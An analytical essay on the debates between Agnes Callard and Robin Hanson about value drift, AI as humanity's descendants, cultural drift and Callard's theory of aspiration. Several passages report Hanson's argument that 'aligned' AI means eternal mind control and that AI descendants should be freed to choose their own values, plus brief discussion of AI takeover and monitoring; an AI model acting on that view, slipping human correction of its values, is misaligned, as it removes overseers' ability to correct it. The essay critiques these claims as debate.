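# Agnes Callard and Robin Hanson on changing values and future descendants

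## Hanson's case for accepting descendants with different values

The philosopher Agnes Callard and the economist Robin Hanson have argued, mostly on their podcast *Minds Almost Meeting*, about how people should regard descendants whose values differ from their own. Callard teaches at the University of Chicago and Hanson at George Mason University. Hanson worked as an AI researcher from 1984 to 1993 and writes about the long-run future. In the blog post that launched the podcast, also titled *Minds Almost Meeting*, he listed how the two differ. Hanson comes from science and economics and likes to fit a new question into a large formal system, while Callard comes from the humanities and relies on little beyond simple logic. The difference that matters most for a dispute about changing values is that Hanson explains people by what shaped them in the past, and Callard by what they aspire to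 become.

Value drift is change over time in what people or their successors care about, whether or not anyone chose it. Value lock-in means fixing the values of future people or machines so that they cannot change. AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act on intended goals and values. Parents have only loose control over what their children will care about, but the makers of a machine may have much more control over its values. AI therefore raises the stakes of both drift and lock-in, because careless makers could start a drift that nobody wanted, and overconfident ones could bind every later generation to one generation's opinions. According to a reply to the online post *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk*, humanity has time to spend more than ten years out of a billion on understanding drift before allowing much of it, but never allowing it would permanently stifle the future.

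### The argument from descent

In Info-Tech Research Group's *Robin Hanson* (2026), Hanson told the interviewer Geoff Nielsen that ancestors from thousands of years ago would admire much of modern life but might refuse to accept modern people as their descendants. Modern people have stopped worshipping their ancestors, dropped the ancestors' gods and abandoned traditions that the ancestors thought essential. Yet people today claim these ancestors without hesitation. Hanson expects that AIs will likewise think of themselves as human and as continuous with us, whether or not we would have agreed. He is probably right about how successors feel, but this leaves open whether the ancestors, by their own standards, lost something worth keeping.

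In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Lantz reports a debate in which Hanson told Katja Grace, who worries about value drift, that values will keep changing because they follow circumstances. He argued that farming put people under pressure to adopt one set of values, and that wealth has since relaxed the pressure. People have therefore partly gone back to the ways of foragers at home (promiscuity, democracy, travel, art), while at work they accept more hierarchy and obedience than ever. Hanson's most confident prediction was that our descendants will be adaptive, meaning that their traits will help them survive, spread and leave copies in whatever environment they live in.

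Hanson extends his case to machines in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, an essay published in Quillette in August 2023. He uses "genes" to mean whatever parts of a person code for behaviour, in that person and in later generations. For billions of years these were mostly in DNA, but Hanson says that for at least the last ten thousand years most human "genes" have been in culture. He argues that people who build AIs to share their world will give them human tendencies, including awe, laughter, friendship, markets, law and liberty, and that AIs that build better AIs will tend to pass these on. AIs therefore pass on our "genes" and are, in Hanson's sense, our descendants.

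Hanson argues that evolution made people suspicious of rivals who live alongside them, even very similar ones such as cousins, but indulgent towards their descendants, even very different ones. He thinks people who fear AI are treating descendants as rivals. He compares their fear to an argument that nobody should be allowed to leave Earth because, although Earth people dominate now, space is far bigger, so space people will one day dominate and might kill everyone on Earth. Hanson replies that taking sides could make sense once both populations exist, but before any space people exist there is no rival to oppose, only two possible lines of descendants. In his view, AIs are also descendants, who will expand into the space of possible minds.

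The essay concludes that we should free our artificial descendants to adapt and to choose what they become. It also says that people who demand "aligned" AI mean AI under total and eternal mind control. That describes locking in an AI's goals forever, which alignment doesn't require. A system can act on its makers' intended goals today while the makers, or their grandchildren, keep the power to revise those goals.

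### From what selection favours to what people should want

Fighting one's descendants for being strange is "a huge evolutionary mistake", according to the Quillette essay. That may be true, but a mistake by evolution's standard is a failure to leave copies, and people make that mistake deliberately whenever they use contraception, without thinking that they have reasoned badly. The argument needs another premise to get from what selection favours to what anyone should want, and the essay doesn't include one.

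The argument still works against people who fear AI only because of a gut reaction to strange and powerful others. If that reaction evolved to protect a lineage from its rivals, and AIs belong to the lineage, then the reaction has misfired. Others fear that AIs will kill people now alive, which Hanson accepts would be bad. He responds with a forecast that, because developers often monitor and test AI agents, a turn to murder would have to be both sudden and radical. He debated this almost twenty years ago with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of the view that advanced AI will probably kill everyone. Hanson granted that AIs would eventually run the world but denied that one machine in a basement would take it over in a weekend. Calling AIs descendants doesn't settle whether the change will be gradual enough for people to watch what AIs come to value and adjust as they go, or so sudden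 that the first system's values may stand.

Hanson does offer a premise about value in the Info-Tech Research Group interview. He cares little whether the future shares his culture's values. He mainly wants people to be alive and doing things they get value from, and humanity to grow in capacity, wisdom and extent, so long as its members are about as content, or find life about as meaningful, as most humans ever did. Unlike the appeal to selection, this premise could justify welcoming AIs, but only if they meet that condition. Machines with nobody among them to find life meaningful would fail it, even if selection favored them and they spread across the galaxy.

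### A child and a designed machine

Hanson means "descendant" literally. In the 2026 interview, he defines it as a technical term in Darwinian theory for a later thing that arose from you and shares features with you because you caused it to have them. He answers the objection that a machine is not flesh and blood by saying that humans already added a new channel of inheritance alongside DNA when they began to copy each other's behaviour, and that design would be another.

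The definition is coherent but very broad. A computer virus has features that its author gave it and makes copies of itself, yet nobody owes it a parent's indulgence. The argument therefore depends on which features are passed on, and the essay offers a prediction about what AI makers will want. It treats tendencies to "express and value" things like love and friendship as if expressing and valuing came together, but customers might pay for a machine that expresses friendship convincingly, whatever it values.

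An AI's designer also has more choice than a parent. No parent designs a child's human psychology, whereas the designer picks from what Hanson calls a vast space of possible minds. Hanson thinks hostility makes no sense before such minds exist, but that is also when choosing among them is easiest and wrongs nobody. The space analogy hides this, because the first people to leave Earth would be ordinary humans. In the same analogy, he concedes in brackets that some hostility might make sense for people who expect their own descendants to be less suited to space. Applied to AI, that covers anyone who expects their biological grandchildren to lose out to machines, which could be most people on his forecast of who will run the world. He avoids this by counting cultural heirs alongside biological ones, but a parent may reasonably refuse to accept cultural heirs in place of biological ones.

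The word "descendant" best fits brain emulations, or "ems", the case Hanson has studied most. His book *The Age of Em*, published about ten years ago, describes a world of these computer models of particular human brains, which their owners can run and copy. Hanson chose ems because enough is known about human brains for him to work out the scenario in detail, including an economy that might double every month. He claimed only that such a world had at least a 1 percent chance of coming about, which in his view was enough to deserve one in a hundred books on the future. An em would inherit a whole human mind, while a language model takes in a vast amount of human writing and some other design might take in much less. Descent by Hanson's definition therefore comes in degrees, though he treats it in his argument as a yes-or-no matter.

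### Cultural drift

For decades Hanson wrote about all this cheerfully, but his writing turned bleak a few years ago, according to *Considerations on Cultural Drift*. He explained his reasoning to Ivan in a long interview, *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*. Standard growth models imply that innovation slows to a stop if population declines, which made falling fertility look like a very large problem. Its immediate causes were roughly half a dozen cultural trends, all lowering fertility. Hanson concluded that the process that shapes cultures had broken.

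His theory borrows a distinction from biology. Some features can vary within a species, and selection improves them there. Others have to be common to all members or they could not mate, so these can improve only if many species exist and some die out. Cultures work the same way, Hanson holds. Technology and music vary freely inside a culture, while norms about marriage, parenting or government bind everyone in it and improve only through competition between cultures. Picture each culture as a point and the set of workable ways of life as a region that moves. Points inside the region multiply and points outside it shrink. Whether the cloud of points keeps up depends on four quantities, and Hanson thinks that all four have gone the wrong way:

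| | Around 1700 | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cultures | Hundreds of thousands, with about a thousand people each | One global elite culture in many respects; perhaps ten on a generous count |
| Strength of selection | Famine, plague and war finish off cultures that go wrong | Wealth, health and peace keep them going |
| Pace of outside change | World economy doubles in about 1,000 years | It doubles in under 20 years |
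| Change from within | Cultures try to stay as they are | Activists and youth movements seek change |

Hanson calls the result cultural drift. Norms keep changing, but selection between societies no longer weeds out the bad changes. Fertility is his clearest evidence, and he admits that other trends are harder to judge. His biological evidence is also weaker than it sounds. He says that more of today's life descends from fragmented habitats such as rivers and reefs, where species are small and numerous, than from large open ones, but he had no figure ready when Ivan asked how much more. Ivan also pointed out that ideas pass between cultures far more easily than genes pass between species. Hanson agreed that the boundaries between cultures differ from one behaviour to the next, and said he worries about norms that nearly the whole world enforces together.

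If nothing intervenes, Hanson expects something like the fall of Rome, with population, the economy and innovation declining in turn and insular, fertile groups taking over. He suggests these groups could be the Amish and the Haredim (strictly Orthodox Jews). The Amish number about 400,000 and have doubled every 20 years for a century. At that rate they would reach some 400 million in two centuries and 13 billion in three, if their children stayed Amish and they had enough room.

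Ivan asked why someone who welcomes AI descendants cares so much about cultural drift. Part of the answer is that Hanson defines it differently from value drift, so he can consistently fear it while accepting value drift. Value drift may be adaptive, as when people who took up farming adopted farmers' values, and then those who inherit the new values survive. Cultural drift is change without selection for survival, so it can go a long way towards collapse before anything corrects it.

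But Hanson has another fear that this distinction does not cover. The Amish and the Haredim are adaptive by his own measure, so if adaptiveness were all that counted, their victory would be an improvement. He regards it as a loss because they would probably discard democracy, gender equality and open inquiry, the last of which he values most in his own culture. This is a fear of value drift itself, and it puts him closer to the people who worry about AI's values than the 2023 essay suggests. He offered Ivan a modest remedy, which is for people to pick the few things they care about most and package them with something adaptive that will carry them along. He applies this to AI too, saying that people should ask which AI future they prefer and push towards it, though he considers a future with no AIs too much to ask.

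### AI as the adaptive successor

Hanson has recently connected AI with cultural drift. Daniel Faggella hosts a podcast series on which minds should follow humanity, and the title of Hanson's episode, The Trajectory's *Robin Hanson*, gives his criterion that a successor must be adaptive. In a short blog post, *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, Hanson is a little more hopeful. Most people refuse to let capitalism run families or governments, but they seem willing to let it run AIs, and competition for profit could supply the selection that human cultures have lost. This could fail if people love AIs so much that they shield them from the market, or hate them so much that they pass laws to keep them "aligned" to human culture, which would stop AIs from evolving better cultures of their own. He told Nielsen that AIs would plausibly solve the fertility problem by multiplying, but might drift just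 as we do if they all shared one world culture.

A commenter under the post asked why humans should want AI cultures to be more adaptive, when the obvious adaptation is to cut humans out. In the debate that Lantz reports, Grace had raised a similar worry about AIs that just want to make profit. Hanson replied that people already want profit. But most people also want other things, and selection for profit alone gives no reason to expect those to last.

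Hanson relies on shared institutions to keep humans safe. He told Nielsen that workers could kill all the retirees and take their property, but refrain largely because everyone would then wonder who was next. AIs that live under the same legal and financial systems as humans would have the same reason to leave humans alone. The argument is weakest when the victims are easy to tell apart from everyone else. Majorities have more than once seized the property of an identifiable minority while still respecting one another's, and humans would be easy to tell apart from AIs.

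Hanson's estimate of when AI will replace human workers has changed less than his mood. In 2023 he wrote that AIs were "at least decades" from replacing humans on most job tasks. In the 2026 Info-Tech Research Group interview he bets that the present boom is not the last. Bursts of excitement about AI have come roughly every thirty years for over a century, and he expects this one to triple the software industry, an effect as large as the internet's or somewhat larger. Another boom in about thirty years might then bring full replacement of human workers. He allows some chance that it happens this time, and wants insurance against job loss set up now. He bases the bet on the record of earlier booms, not on any limit he has found in present systems, so it depends on this boom being similar to those. The bet is also hard to reconcile with his hope for a cure. Hanson thinks that falling population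 may start to slow growth in about twenty years, and the post makes the cure depend on human-level AI arriving before our civilization falls. By his dates, the decline could start about ten years before that AI arrives.

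## Callard's objections in the conversations on future generations and culture

Hanson and Callard launched their podcast, Minds Almost Meeting, in 2021 with ten episodes. In one of them, *Future Generations*, Callard started with a puzzle about why future people matter to us at all. Changing values came up later, when Hanson asked how different descendants could become before people stopped caring about them.

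### The infertility scenario and the pyramid scheme

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler uses "afterlife" to mean the ordinary human life that will go on after one's own death, according to a review of his book *Death and the Afterlife* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. To show how much people rely on it, he borrows a scenario from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men* in which nobody dies early but no more babies are born. Scheffler thinks most of what people do would then stop seeming worthwhile. Callard told Hanson that the thought panics her more than the thought of her own death does.

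It also made her suspect that humanity is a pyramid scheme. Humanity will end some day, so if a generation's lives have meaning only because meaningful lives come after them, the last generation's lives have none. Then the lives of the generation before have none either, and so on back to the present. Mark Johnston had already published a version of this argument in Boston Review, comparing it to a dinner guest's claim that nobody can flourish without having children who flourish. The last people will have no children, so on this view nobody has ever flourished.

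Johnston separates two easily confused claims. The first is that our lives are worthwhile only if humanity has a future, which by itself rules out worthwhile lives only for the last generation. The second is that our lives are worthwhile only if that future contains worthwhile lives. On the second claim, if the last generation's lives are not worthwhile, neither are those of the generation before, and so on back through every generation. Johnston doubts that anyone can hold the first claim without the second, because a future in which people did nothing except take part in reality shows would depress him as much as no future. The second claim also connects Scheffler's scenario to value drift. If our lives get their meaning from our descendants, then descendants who cared about nothing worthwhile would ruin our lives as well as their own, and we would have a strong reason to control what they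 care about.

Callard had written about the scenario in the magazine *The Point* in March 2020, concluding that Scheffler "had better be wrong". She wants scientists and politicians to delay the end for as long as possible, and scholars in the humanities to prepare people for it. She thinks the last generation will have to be braver than we are. The passengers who fought the hijackers of Flight 93 on 9/11 knew they would probably die, but they could still act for the people who would outlive them. Callard admits she doesn't know what the last generation could care about in the same way, or whether there is an answer.

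Hanson's first reply on the podcast drew on game theory. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, although both do better if both cooperate. If they play many rounds and know which is the last, they have no reason to cooperate in that round, because nobody can punish a betrayal afterwards. That removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. If the players don't know when the game will end, and the chance of its ending in any one round is small, cooperation can survive. Humanity won't know which generation is its last, so each generation can reasonably expect successors.

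This may keep people's spirits up, but it doesn't solve Callard's problem. Ignorance can save cooperation, which unravels because of what the players know, but meaning in the pyramid scheme unravels because of what will happen, whether or not anyone knows the date. Scheffler uses an example to show that people care whether humanity actually has a future. Suppose a powerful being could either restore humanity's future or give us a drug that made us believe in one. Few people would think the two offers equally good. Callard said that being far from the end only makes it easier to deceive ourselves.

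Hanson also replied that people want to belong to something larger than themselves. He said a generation without successors would be lonely like a castaway, who can still think, draw and cook but misses other people. He pointed out that people who find meaning only in helping others face the same regress, since somebody has to get some good out of the help. Callard agreed, and called altruism a pyramid scheme too. She made an exception for shared pursuits, such as a family holiday, because the person who provides them enjoys them too.

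That answers the puzzle, because it drops the idea that present lives get all their meaning from later ones. Johnston answers it in the same way, since he holds that food, conversation, music and stories are worth having whatever happens afterwards. People can still grieve for a lost future, as Hanson's imagined Mars colonists would if they watched an asteroid destroy Earth, but they don't need to control their descendants for their own lives to have value.

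### The transporter and the move to farming

Hanson then asked how much our concern for descendants depends on them sharing our values. A grocer whose family has run the same shop for ten generations might disown children who prefer to write software. He said some readers of *The Age of Em* would rather everything ended than have ems as heirs.

Hanson compared their reaction to a puzzle he learned from a philosophy teacher about the transporter in *Star Trek*. The machine records where a traveller's atoms are, builds a copy on the planet below and throws the old atoms away. If you ask people about to step in whether they will be the person who comes out, about half say yes, but people who have just stepped out all say they are the person who went in. Hanson concluded that people accept the path that led to them much more readily than the path ahead.

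Callard thought this made sense, because people looking back know much more. But then a traveller who hasn't yet gone has no reason to adopt the answer of those who have. Another problem with the analogy is that a copy would say yes even if the original had died, so the fact that everyone who steps out is satisfied proves nothing. Similarly, our contentment with how we turned out is weak evidence about what our ancestors lost. This counts against Hanson, since much of his case rests on how naturally we claim our ancestors.

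Late in the episode, Hanson answered that history can supply some of the missing knowledge. His most dramatic example is the move from foraging to farming, which began roughly 10,000 years ago. Foragers lived in small, egalitarian groups, with little property and plenty of free time. Farmers had war, slavery and class, ate a narrower diet, worked longer hours and caught more diseases. A forager who compared the two lives could sensibly have voted against farming, unable to see what it would eventually make possible. Hanson wants enough examples from history to say that the benefits of a change are "probably there", though he doesn't expect anyone to foresee them.

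The problem with the example is that, if Hanson is right about farmers' lives, hundreds of generations were worse off, and the gains went mostly to people born thousands of years later. Someone could reasonably reject that change even after seeing how it turned out. The historical record is also biased, because societies whose new values destroyed them left few descendants to defend those values.

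Callard asked whether Hanson's strategy was to have a reluctant traveller watch many others go through the transporter, each saying no beforehand and yes afterwards, until the traveller gave in. Hanson said it was, but admitted that he knows many people who accept every human culture in history and still refuse machine minds, which they expect to differ from us far more. Callard compared them to a traveller who says that all those others went through, but "it was just them". Hanson added that perhaps the earlier travellers went to a garden, and this one is going to a metal planet.

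Hanson did not reply to this objection on the podcast. It weakens his argument from history most in the case of AI, where he most needs that argument, because every past change was from humans to other humans, all with human bodies and childhoods.

### Whether anyone can control what descendants value

Callard also doubted that our approval makes much difference. The ancients wanted to stop change too, and every generation complains about the young. Future people can change things without our permission, and our disapproval may even provoke them to change more, just as strict parents can cause bigger rebellions.

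Hanson agreed that if nobody could constrain future values, there would be no point in worrying about them. But he thought that a machine's designer, unlike a parent, might be able to set its taste in music and limit how that taste changes afterwards. Hanson has the stronger argument here, but it helps his opponents at least as much as it helps him. If designers can choose a machine's values, they can choose badly, and they can't excuse a bad choice by saying that the young always go their own way.

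Callard also argues for openness to change. The ancients were deeply attached to small communities, to a particular kind of family and to war as something every man should experience. People gave these up and gained large rewards nobody had foreseen. Callard called Aristotle's mind the most capacious she has encountered, but she thinks he would have described the year 2020 badly. She thinks how far we should accept change depends on how much potential for new kinds of greatness remains. If there is a great deal, we won't be able to predict it and therefore won't be able to control it.

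Hanson replied that we count these changes as gains, but the ancients might not have. Callard accepted that and claimed only that nobody had foreseen the changes. Her argument has two other weaknesses. Unforeseen changes can be losses as easily as gains. And control doesn't require prediction, because someone who locks in a set of values shuts out everything else, foreseen or not. She does establish that nobody can calculate in advance how much would be lost through lock-in, and that the loss grows with the potential it shuts out. That is a good reason to let later generations revise what they inherit, but a much weaker reason to welcome whatever they come up with.

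### Descendants without stories or love

Many people fear that competition will eliminate music, stories and romance until only workaholic machines are left, because they see these things as luxuries that humans have somehow managed to keep. Hanson mentioned an even bleaker version from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which competition also eliminates consciousness, leaving what Bostrom calls a "Disneyland without children."

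Callard thought Hanson couldn't easily accept such descendants and also dismiss the pyramid scheme. He had dismissed it by saying people would still appreciate their lives if no one came after them. But stories and love are a large part of that appreciation. The more we persuade ourselves that lives without them are just as valuable, she argued, the more we detach from our own way of valuing life and stake everything on the future.

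The two positions are compatible if the descendants have goods of their own to enjoy, however strange, but they conflict if the descendants enjoy nothing. Hanson's other remarks in the episode suggest that he too would mind if they enjoyed nothing. Callard asked him whether, if humanity died out, it would console him to know that an alien civilization existed. He said it would, because creatures who find their lives valuable would go on. He expects roughly one such civilization per million galaxies, and a meeting with them in about a billion years. He feels some loyalty to humanity over aliens, but isn't sure how strong it is. Aliens don't descend from us, so his consolation must come from the thought that somebody's life is worth living. Machines with nothing to live for could not console him in that way, even if they were our descendants.

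He also argued that competition need not eliminate these things. He said the things humans treasure are competitive in the sense that they arose through competition. Callard answered that being competitive and having arisen through competition are different claims. She is right, since a thick coat that evolved in an ice age is a burden once the ice has melted. Hanson conceded that it is easier to show where a trait came from than to show that it is still competitive, and that competition also produced war and torture.

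Hanson fell back on a pair of more cautious claims. The first was that if stories are useful, future minds may tell stories of some kind, though perhaps not ours. The second was that traits deep in human nature will be hard for competition to remove unless it replaces human nature altogether. He said that this depth protects human traits better in ems than in newly designed minds, where the same traits need not lie deep. Today's language models are not ems, and the traits they pick up from human writing may not go as deep as they do in people.

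### Competition and conformity

Hanson told Callard that the main choice for the future is between letting competition continue and replacing it with governance. Competition can be wasteful, as in an uncoordinated race to grab territory in space. But a world government would have no rivals to punish its mistakes, and it might suppress speech and innovation. He advised moving toward governance slowly and checking the results.

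He added that the world is already about halfway there. Elites everywhere belong to one community that shares opinions and expels people who dissent. By his account, health officials had their own recommendations early in the pandemic, but elites around the world discussed it and settled on a policy. The experts then went along with it, and so did nearly the whole world. He would have liked some country to try variolation, deliberate infection with a small dose, but none would allow it.

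Callard replied that competition had produced this conformity. Open borders and global exchange set everyone competing for places at the same top schools, and people who compete for the same prizes become alike, so she argued that Hanson's two paths were really one. Hanson answered that competition within a society makes people alike, but competition between separate societies does not, and that long distances and language barriers used to keep societies separate. Callard asked what could separate them now, since closing borders and locking down the internet would take heavy regulation, which is governance again. Hanson said he wasn't offering a solution, but he mentioned colonies around other stars, which are a long way off, the chance that China's elite will go its own way, and new forms of government with more internal competition.

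They took this further in the *Cultural evolution* episode of Minds Almost Meeting. By then falling fertility had convinced Hanson that the loss of competing cultures is dangerous, a worry he calls cultural drift, and he wanted the world to tolerate more variety. Callard replied that tolerance doesn't produce the kind of variety he needs, and that intolerance is "how you sustain the variety". She gave the example of her own books, which she arranges by colour. If everyone lets her do this, the habit may spread, but it won't create a new culture. That would require rainbow-shelf people who refused to mix with anyone else.

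Hanson blamed people who force shared norms on everyone, such as the bioethicists who oppose organ sales worldwide. Callard thought nobody was forcing anyone. In her view, people who want to work together need common rules, just as she won't talk with Hanson unless he stops interrupting her. She thought people become more alike as they cooperate more widely. She told Hanson he sounded like an opponent of globalization and of gains from trade, and he said he was shocked himself.

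She also asked whether one big culture had just happened to settle on low fertility, or whether cooperation on that scale leads to it. Hanson suspects a deeper link but didn't explain it. If low fertility arose by chance, the culture might correct itself, but if cooperation on that scale causes it, people would have to give up some of that cooperation to raise fertility.

Callard summed up Hanson's remedy as "cultivate cults" and said the world would have to tolerate groups that cut their children off from outside opportunities, which many people would call child abuse. If such a group succeeded, she added, it might grow, start cooperating with its neighbours and repeat the cycle.

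None of this shows that Hanson's fear is mistaken, and Callard hardly disputes that selection between cultures has weakened. She objects to his hope of restoring it easily. This is her most damaging objection, because he grants most of its steps. It also bears on his later suggestion that AIs competing for profit could restore selection. By her reasoning, AIs that compete in one world market would tend to become alike as well.

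### The crisis of culture

In October 2025, the two discussed *The Crisis of Culture*, a book by the French scholar Olivier Roy, in the Minds Almost Meeting episode *The Clash of Culture*. This time Callard was the one who worried, because she thought Roy might be right that culture itself is coming to an end. She didn't address Hanson's fear that culture is drifting somewhere bad.

Roy's thesis, as Callard explained it, is that explicit codes are replacing unstated shared understandings. She illustrated these with an example from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle and the anthropologist Clifford Geertz. The same movement of an eyelid can be a twitch, a wink, a parody of a wink or a rehearsal for the parody, and only people who share a culture can tell which. When people no longer share that much culture, they write rules. She quoted a college's policy on sexual consent, which promised to ensure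 that sex was "a positive experience for everyone involved".

Hanson thought Roy had mistaken an early stage of world culture for its final state. French villages once had their own customs and even languages, and to the villagers, French national culture must have seemed like little more than laws and schoolbooks. It developed into a full culture in less than a century. Hanson saw the same thing happening to world culture. A century ago, the Soviet Union could have everybody vote for the one party and call that democracy, but today people would laugh at the claim.

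This makes Roy's problem less worrying but Hanson's more so, because he fears a single world culture that keeps getting richer and has no rivals. Callard suggested why such a culture might also guard its values closely. Among the Jews she grew up with, a person belonged by birth and practice and was fairly free to believe anything, whereas Christians belong by believing, so they can't question certain beliefs. She thinks liberal societies are like Christianity in this way. If she is right, a world culture held together by shared values could lock them in without anyone planning it.

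Callard and Hanson also discussed AI as a force for cultural sameness. When Callard described Roy's thesis to some acquaintances, they objected that online subcultures are full of symbols that outsiders can't read. She put some of these into ChatGPT, and it explained them. She argued that no local culture can stay closed for long, because developers keep retraining such systems on new internet data. That would make it harder to start the insular groups that Hanson wants the world to tolerate, unless they stay largely offline, like the Amish.

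## Aspiration and the dispute over how values change

The episodes on descendants and culture discuss how values change from one generation to the next, while Callard's own research is about how they change within a single life. In her book *Aspiration: The Agency of Becoming* (2018), she argues that people can rationally set out to care about something new before they fully understand why it is worth caring about. If she is right, a change of values can be a kind of learning. Hanson wasn't convinced that people's basic values change this way, and he usually reasons with a theory of choice in which they stay fixed.

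### Learning to care about something new

Most adults care about things that meant nothing to them as children. Callard thinks we make ourselves into the people we become, but more by learning than by deciding. She told Richard Marshall, in an interview for 3:AM magazine, that two obvious explanations fail. The first, that other people and events made us care, leaves out the work many of us put in. The second is that we decided to care, but a teenager who hardly knows what philosophy is can't decide to become a philosopher for the sake of what philosophers get out of it.

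She calls this process aspiration. In the Minds Almost Meeting episode *Aspiration*, she defined it as the extended, rational process of acquiring a new intrinsic value, meaning something a person values for its own sake. By "rational" she means that the person does it and doesn't just undergo it. Someone who learns to enjoy exercise in order to be healthy is practicing what Callard calls self-cultivation, not aspiration, because they valued health all along. Someone who sets out to make a million dollars, knowing exactly what they want from it, has an ambition, however long it takes. Ambition can turn into aspiration, as when people take up a career for its known rewards and then discover how much they have to learn about the life that comes with it.

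Callard adds that nobody can aspire to something bad, because aspiring is learning and "you cannot learn what is not the case". Robert Hartman's review of *Aspiration* (2019) gives the example that one cannot aspire to be a gangster. This makes "aspiration" a word for success, like "learning". But a recruit coming to love a vile cause may have the same sense as an aspirant of seeing more and more in it, and Callard accepts that aspirants can't be certain they are on the right track. Her theory therefore describes a good change of values but doesn't help anyone recognise one while it is happening.

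### Acting for a value one only partly grasps

Callard's main example is a pair of students in a music appreciation class. The philosopher Paul Katsafanas calls them Brad and Jane in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration* (2019). Brad wants a good grade and would happily get it without coming to care about music. Jane wants a good grade too, but she would refuse any shortcut that left her unable to appreciate music. She can't say what she expects to get from it. Unlike a music lover, she may have to promise herself chocolate to sit through a symphony.

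Jane's reason for listening is hard to state. If she says that music is valuable in itself, she claims a love she doesn't have yet. If she says she wants the grade, she sounds like Brad. Callard first set out her solution in *Proleptic Reasons* (2016), where "proleptic" means anticipating. She holds that Jane has one reason with two faces. The near face appeals to the person Jane is now, who wants a grade and perhaps wants to seem cultured. The far face is the value of music as Jane will see it if she succeeds. Jane is embarrassed that grades still move her, and Callard argues that this embarrassment is part of an attempt to acquire a new desire, rather than one more desire for her to satisfy.

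Katsafanas agrees that people try to acquire values, but doubts that this requires a new kind of reason. He used to hate running, though he liked being outdoors, clearing his mind and having a challenge. He set out to enjoy the running itself, and eventually he did. As it became easier, one reason against it disappeared, and he noticed new reasons in its favour, such as the sense of control over his fatigue. He had ordinary reasons to run at every stage, though those reasons changed.

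Callard also argues that Jane's two motives can't simply be added together. Katsafanas replies that this is common. A good athlete wants to win, but only against opponents who might beat him. He wouldn't be satisfied by beating children, or by making the contest harder for himself by putting rocks in his own socks. We can understand him without a theory of two-faced reasons. Jane also isn't unusual in being unable to explain her goal, since most people have only a rough idea of what they are after.

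Katsafanas is largely right that aspiration can be explained without proleptic reasons. Jane's reason for going to class can simply be that people she respects love music and she wants to find out what they hear in it. Ben Wolfson (2024), in *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, adds that Callard's aspirants never seem to want to do the thing they are learning to love. Someone who only partly grasps music can already be attracted to it, and that attraction then explains the effort. But neither criticism gives Hanson much support. Katsafanas's preferences changed as he ran, so his explanation still includes a change in values.

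### Transformative experience

The philosopher L. A. Paul raised a related problem in her book *Transformative Experience* (2014). Some experiences teach us things we couldn't have learned any other way, and also change what we care about. Paul (2019) illustrates this with the choice to become a vampire. Only vampires know what being a vampire is like, so a human can't compare the two lives beforehand. Her everyday example is having a child.

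Transformative choices challenge standard decision theory. In that theory, an agent has beliefs about how likely each outcome is and preferences about how good it would be. The agent weights each outcome's value by its probability and picks the option with the highest total. New information changes the agent's beliefs but not their preferences. Someone facing a transformative choice doesn't know what value to give the new life, and may come out of it with different preferences. *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory II* (2014), a post on the philosophy blog M-Phi, points out that the standard theory has no rule for whether to use current or future preferences.

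According to a review of *Transformative Experience* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Paul favours choosing based on whether we want to discover what the new life is like, good or bad. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists other proposals, including relying on the testimony of people who have had the experience and treating our present and future selves as a group whose members' interests all count.

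In Phi Beta Kappa's *Lebowitz Award Winners on How We Reason in Moments of Transformation*, Callard and Paul agree that choosing whether to marry is unlike choosing between a car and a vacation. Charles Darwin listed the pros and cons of marriage, which Callard finds a bit absurd because marrying would change the man who was weighing them. Paul worries that people facing such a choice fool themselves into thinking they can compare their possible lives, but Callard thinks most of them know they can't. She says they ask for advice and feel insecure, even ashamed, and she considers this humility rational.

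This answer works well when the change is gradual and people can turn back, as Jane can by dropping the class after a month. It works less well for parents, who have to take the irreversible step before they do most of the learning.

They also talked about people who leave instructions for their medical care and then, once they are ill, want something else. Paul asked which self should be in charge. Callard said always deferring to the later self would deprive people of a kind of autonomy, since they sometimes want authority over their future selves. She therefore doesn't think later values take priority just because they come later.

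### Paris and mushrooms

Hanson found aspiration a strange idea. He told Callard that he had mainly heard of value change as something people fear AI will bring, not as something they want for themselves. He asked her what exactly changes when someone learns to love Paris. A visitor who always liked quiet streets and well-spaced lights, and finds them in Paris, has only learned a fact about the city. Callard agreed, but she would count it as a change if someone who had always hated walking in cities at night came to like it in Paris.

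To Hanson, that sounded like trying mushrooms. Suppose a man who is sure he dislikes them enjoys a lasagna and then learns it contained a few. Next he likes a brown sauce that turns out to be mushroom sauce. Finally he eats a plate of only mushrooms and has to admit that he likes them. He would have liked them twelve years earlier if he had tried them.

Hanson then put this in terms of decision theory. The possible states of the world include some in which I am a person who likes Paris and some in which I am not. How much I value each state never changes, but I learn from evidence which one I am in. Suppose that studying music is worth 10 to me if I am the sort who will love it and −2 if I am not. If I put the chance that I will love it at 0.3, the expected value is 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 2 = 1.6. If a few good concerts raise the chance to 0.8, the expected value rises to 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 2 = 7.6,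 though neither payoff has changed. On Callard's account, the effort changes the payoffs themselves. An evening of Schubert might be worth 1 to me today and 10 after two years of listening, without my having loved Schubert all along and not known it.

Callard replied that, trivially, people had the potential to do whatever they end up doing. Someone who learns geometry could say, "I was always the sort of person who would believe this theorem", but they didn't know the theorem before the lesson. She also distinguished learning new mathematics from finding that you remember mathematics you thought you had forgotten. Coming to love Paris usually involves going there, whereas therapy might reveal a value you already hold.

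Hanson describes the mushroom case better, and Callard more or less accepted his description. She said aspiration lies on a spectrum, and that at one end all you have to do is try the thing. His reading is less convincing for music or philosophy, where people may train for years before they can follow what is going on. He can still say they were always the sort who would love it after training, but he could say that about any change, so it gives us no reason to think their values stayed the same.

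### Whether the difference matters

Hanson asked whether any of this would change what people do. Callard conceded a lot in her first answer, saying she could accept a view of values like Plato's view of mathematics, in which we saw all mathematical truths in a past life and recollect them when we learn. Her condition was that it leave open that everyone might have the same values to recollect. She seems to care less about whether the value is new to the person than about whether it is really there in the music. On Hanson's view, the student discovers something about himself, so people who never come to love music may be missing nothing. If Callard is right that the student discovers something about music, those people are missing something, whatever their preferences.

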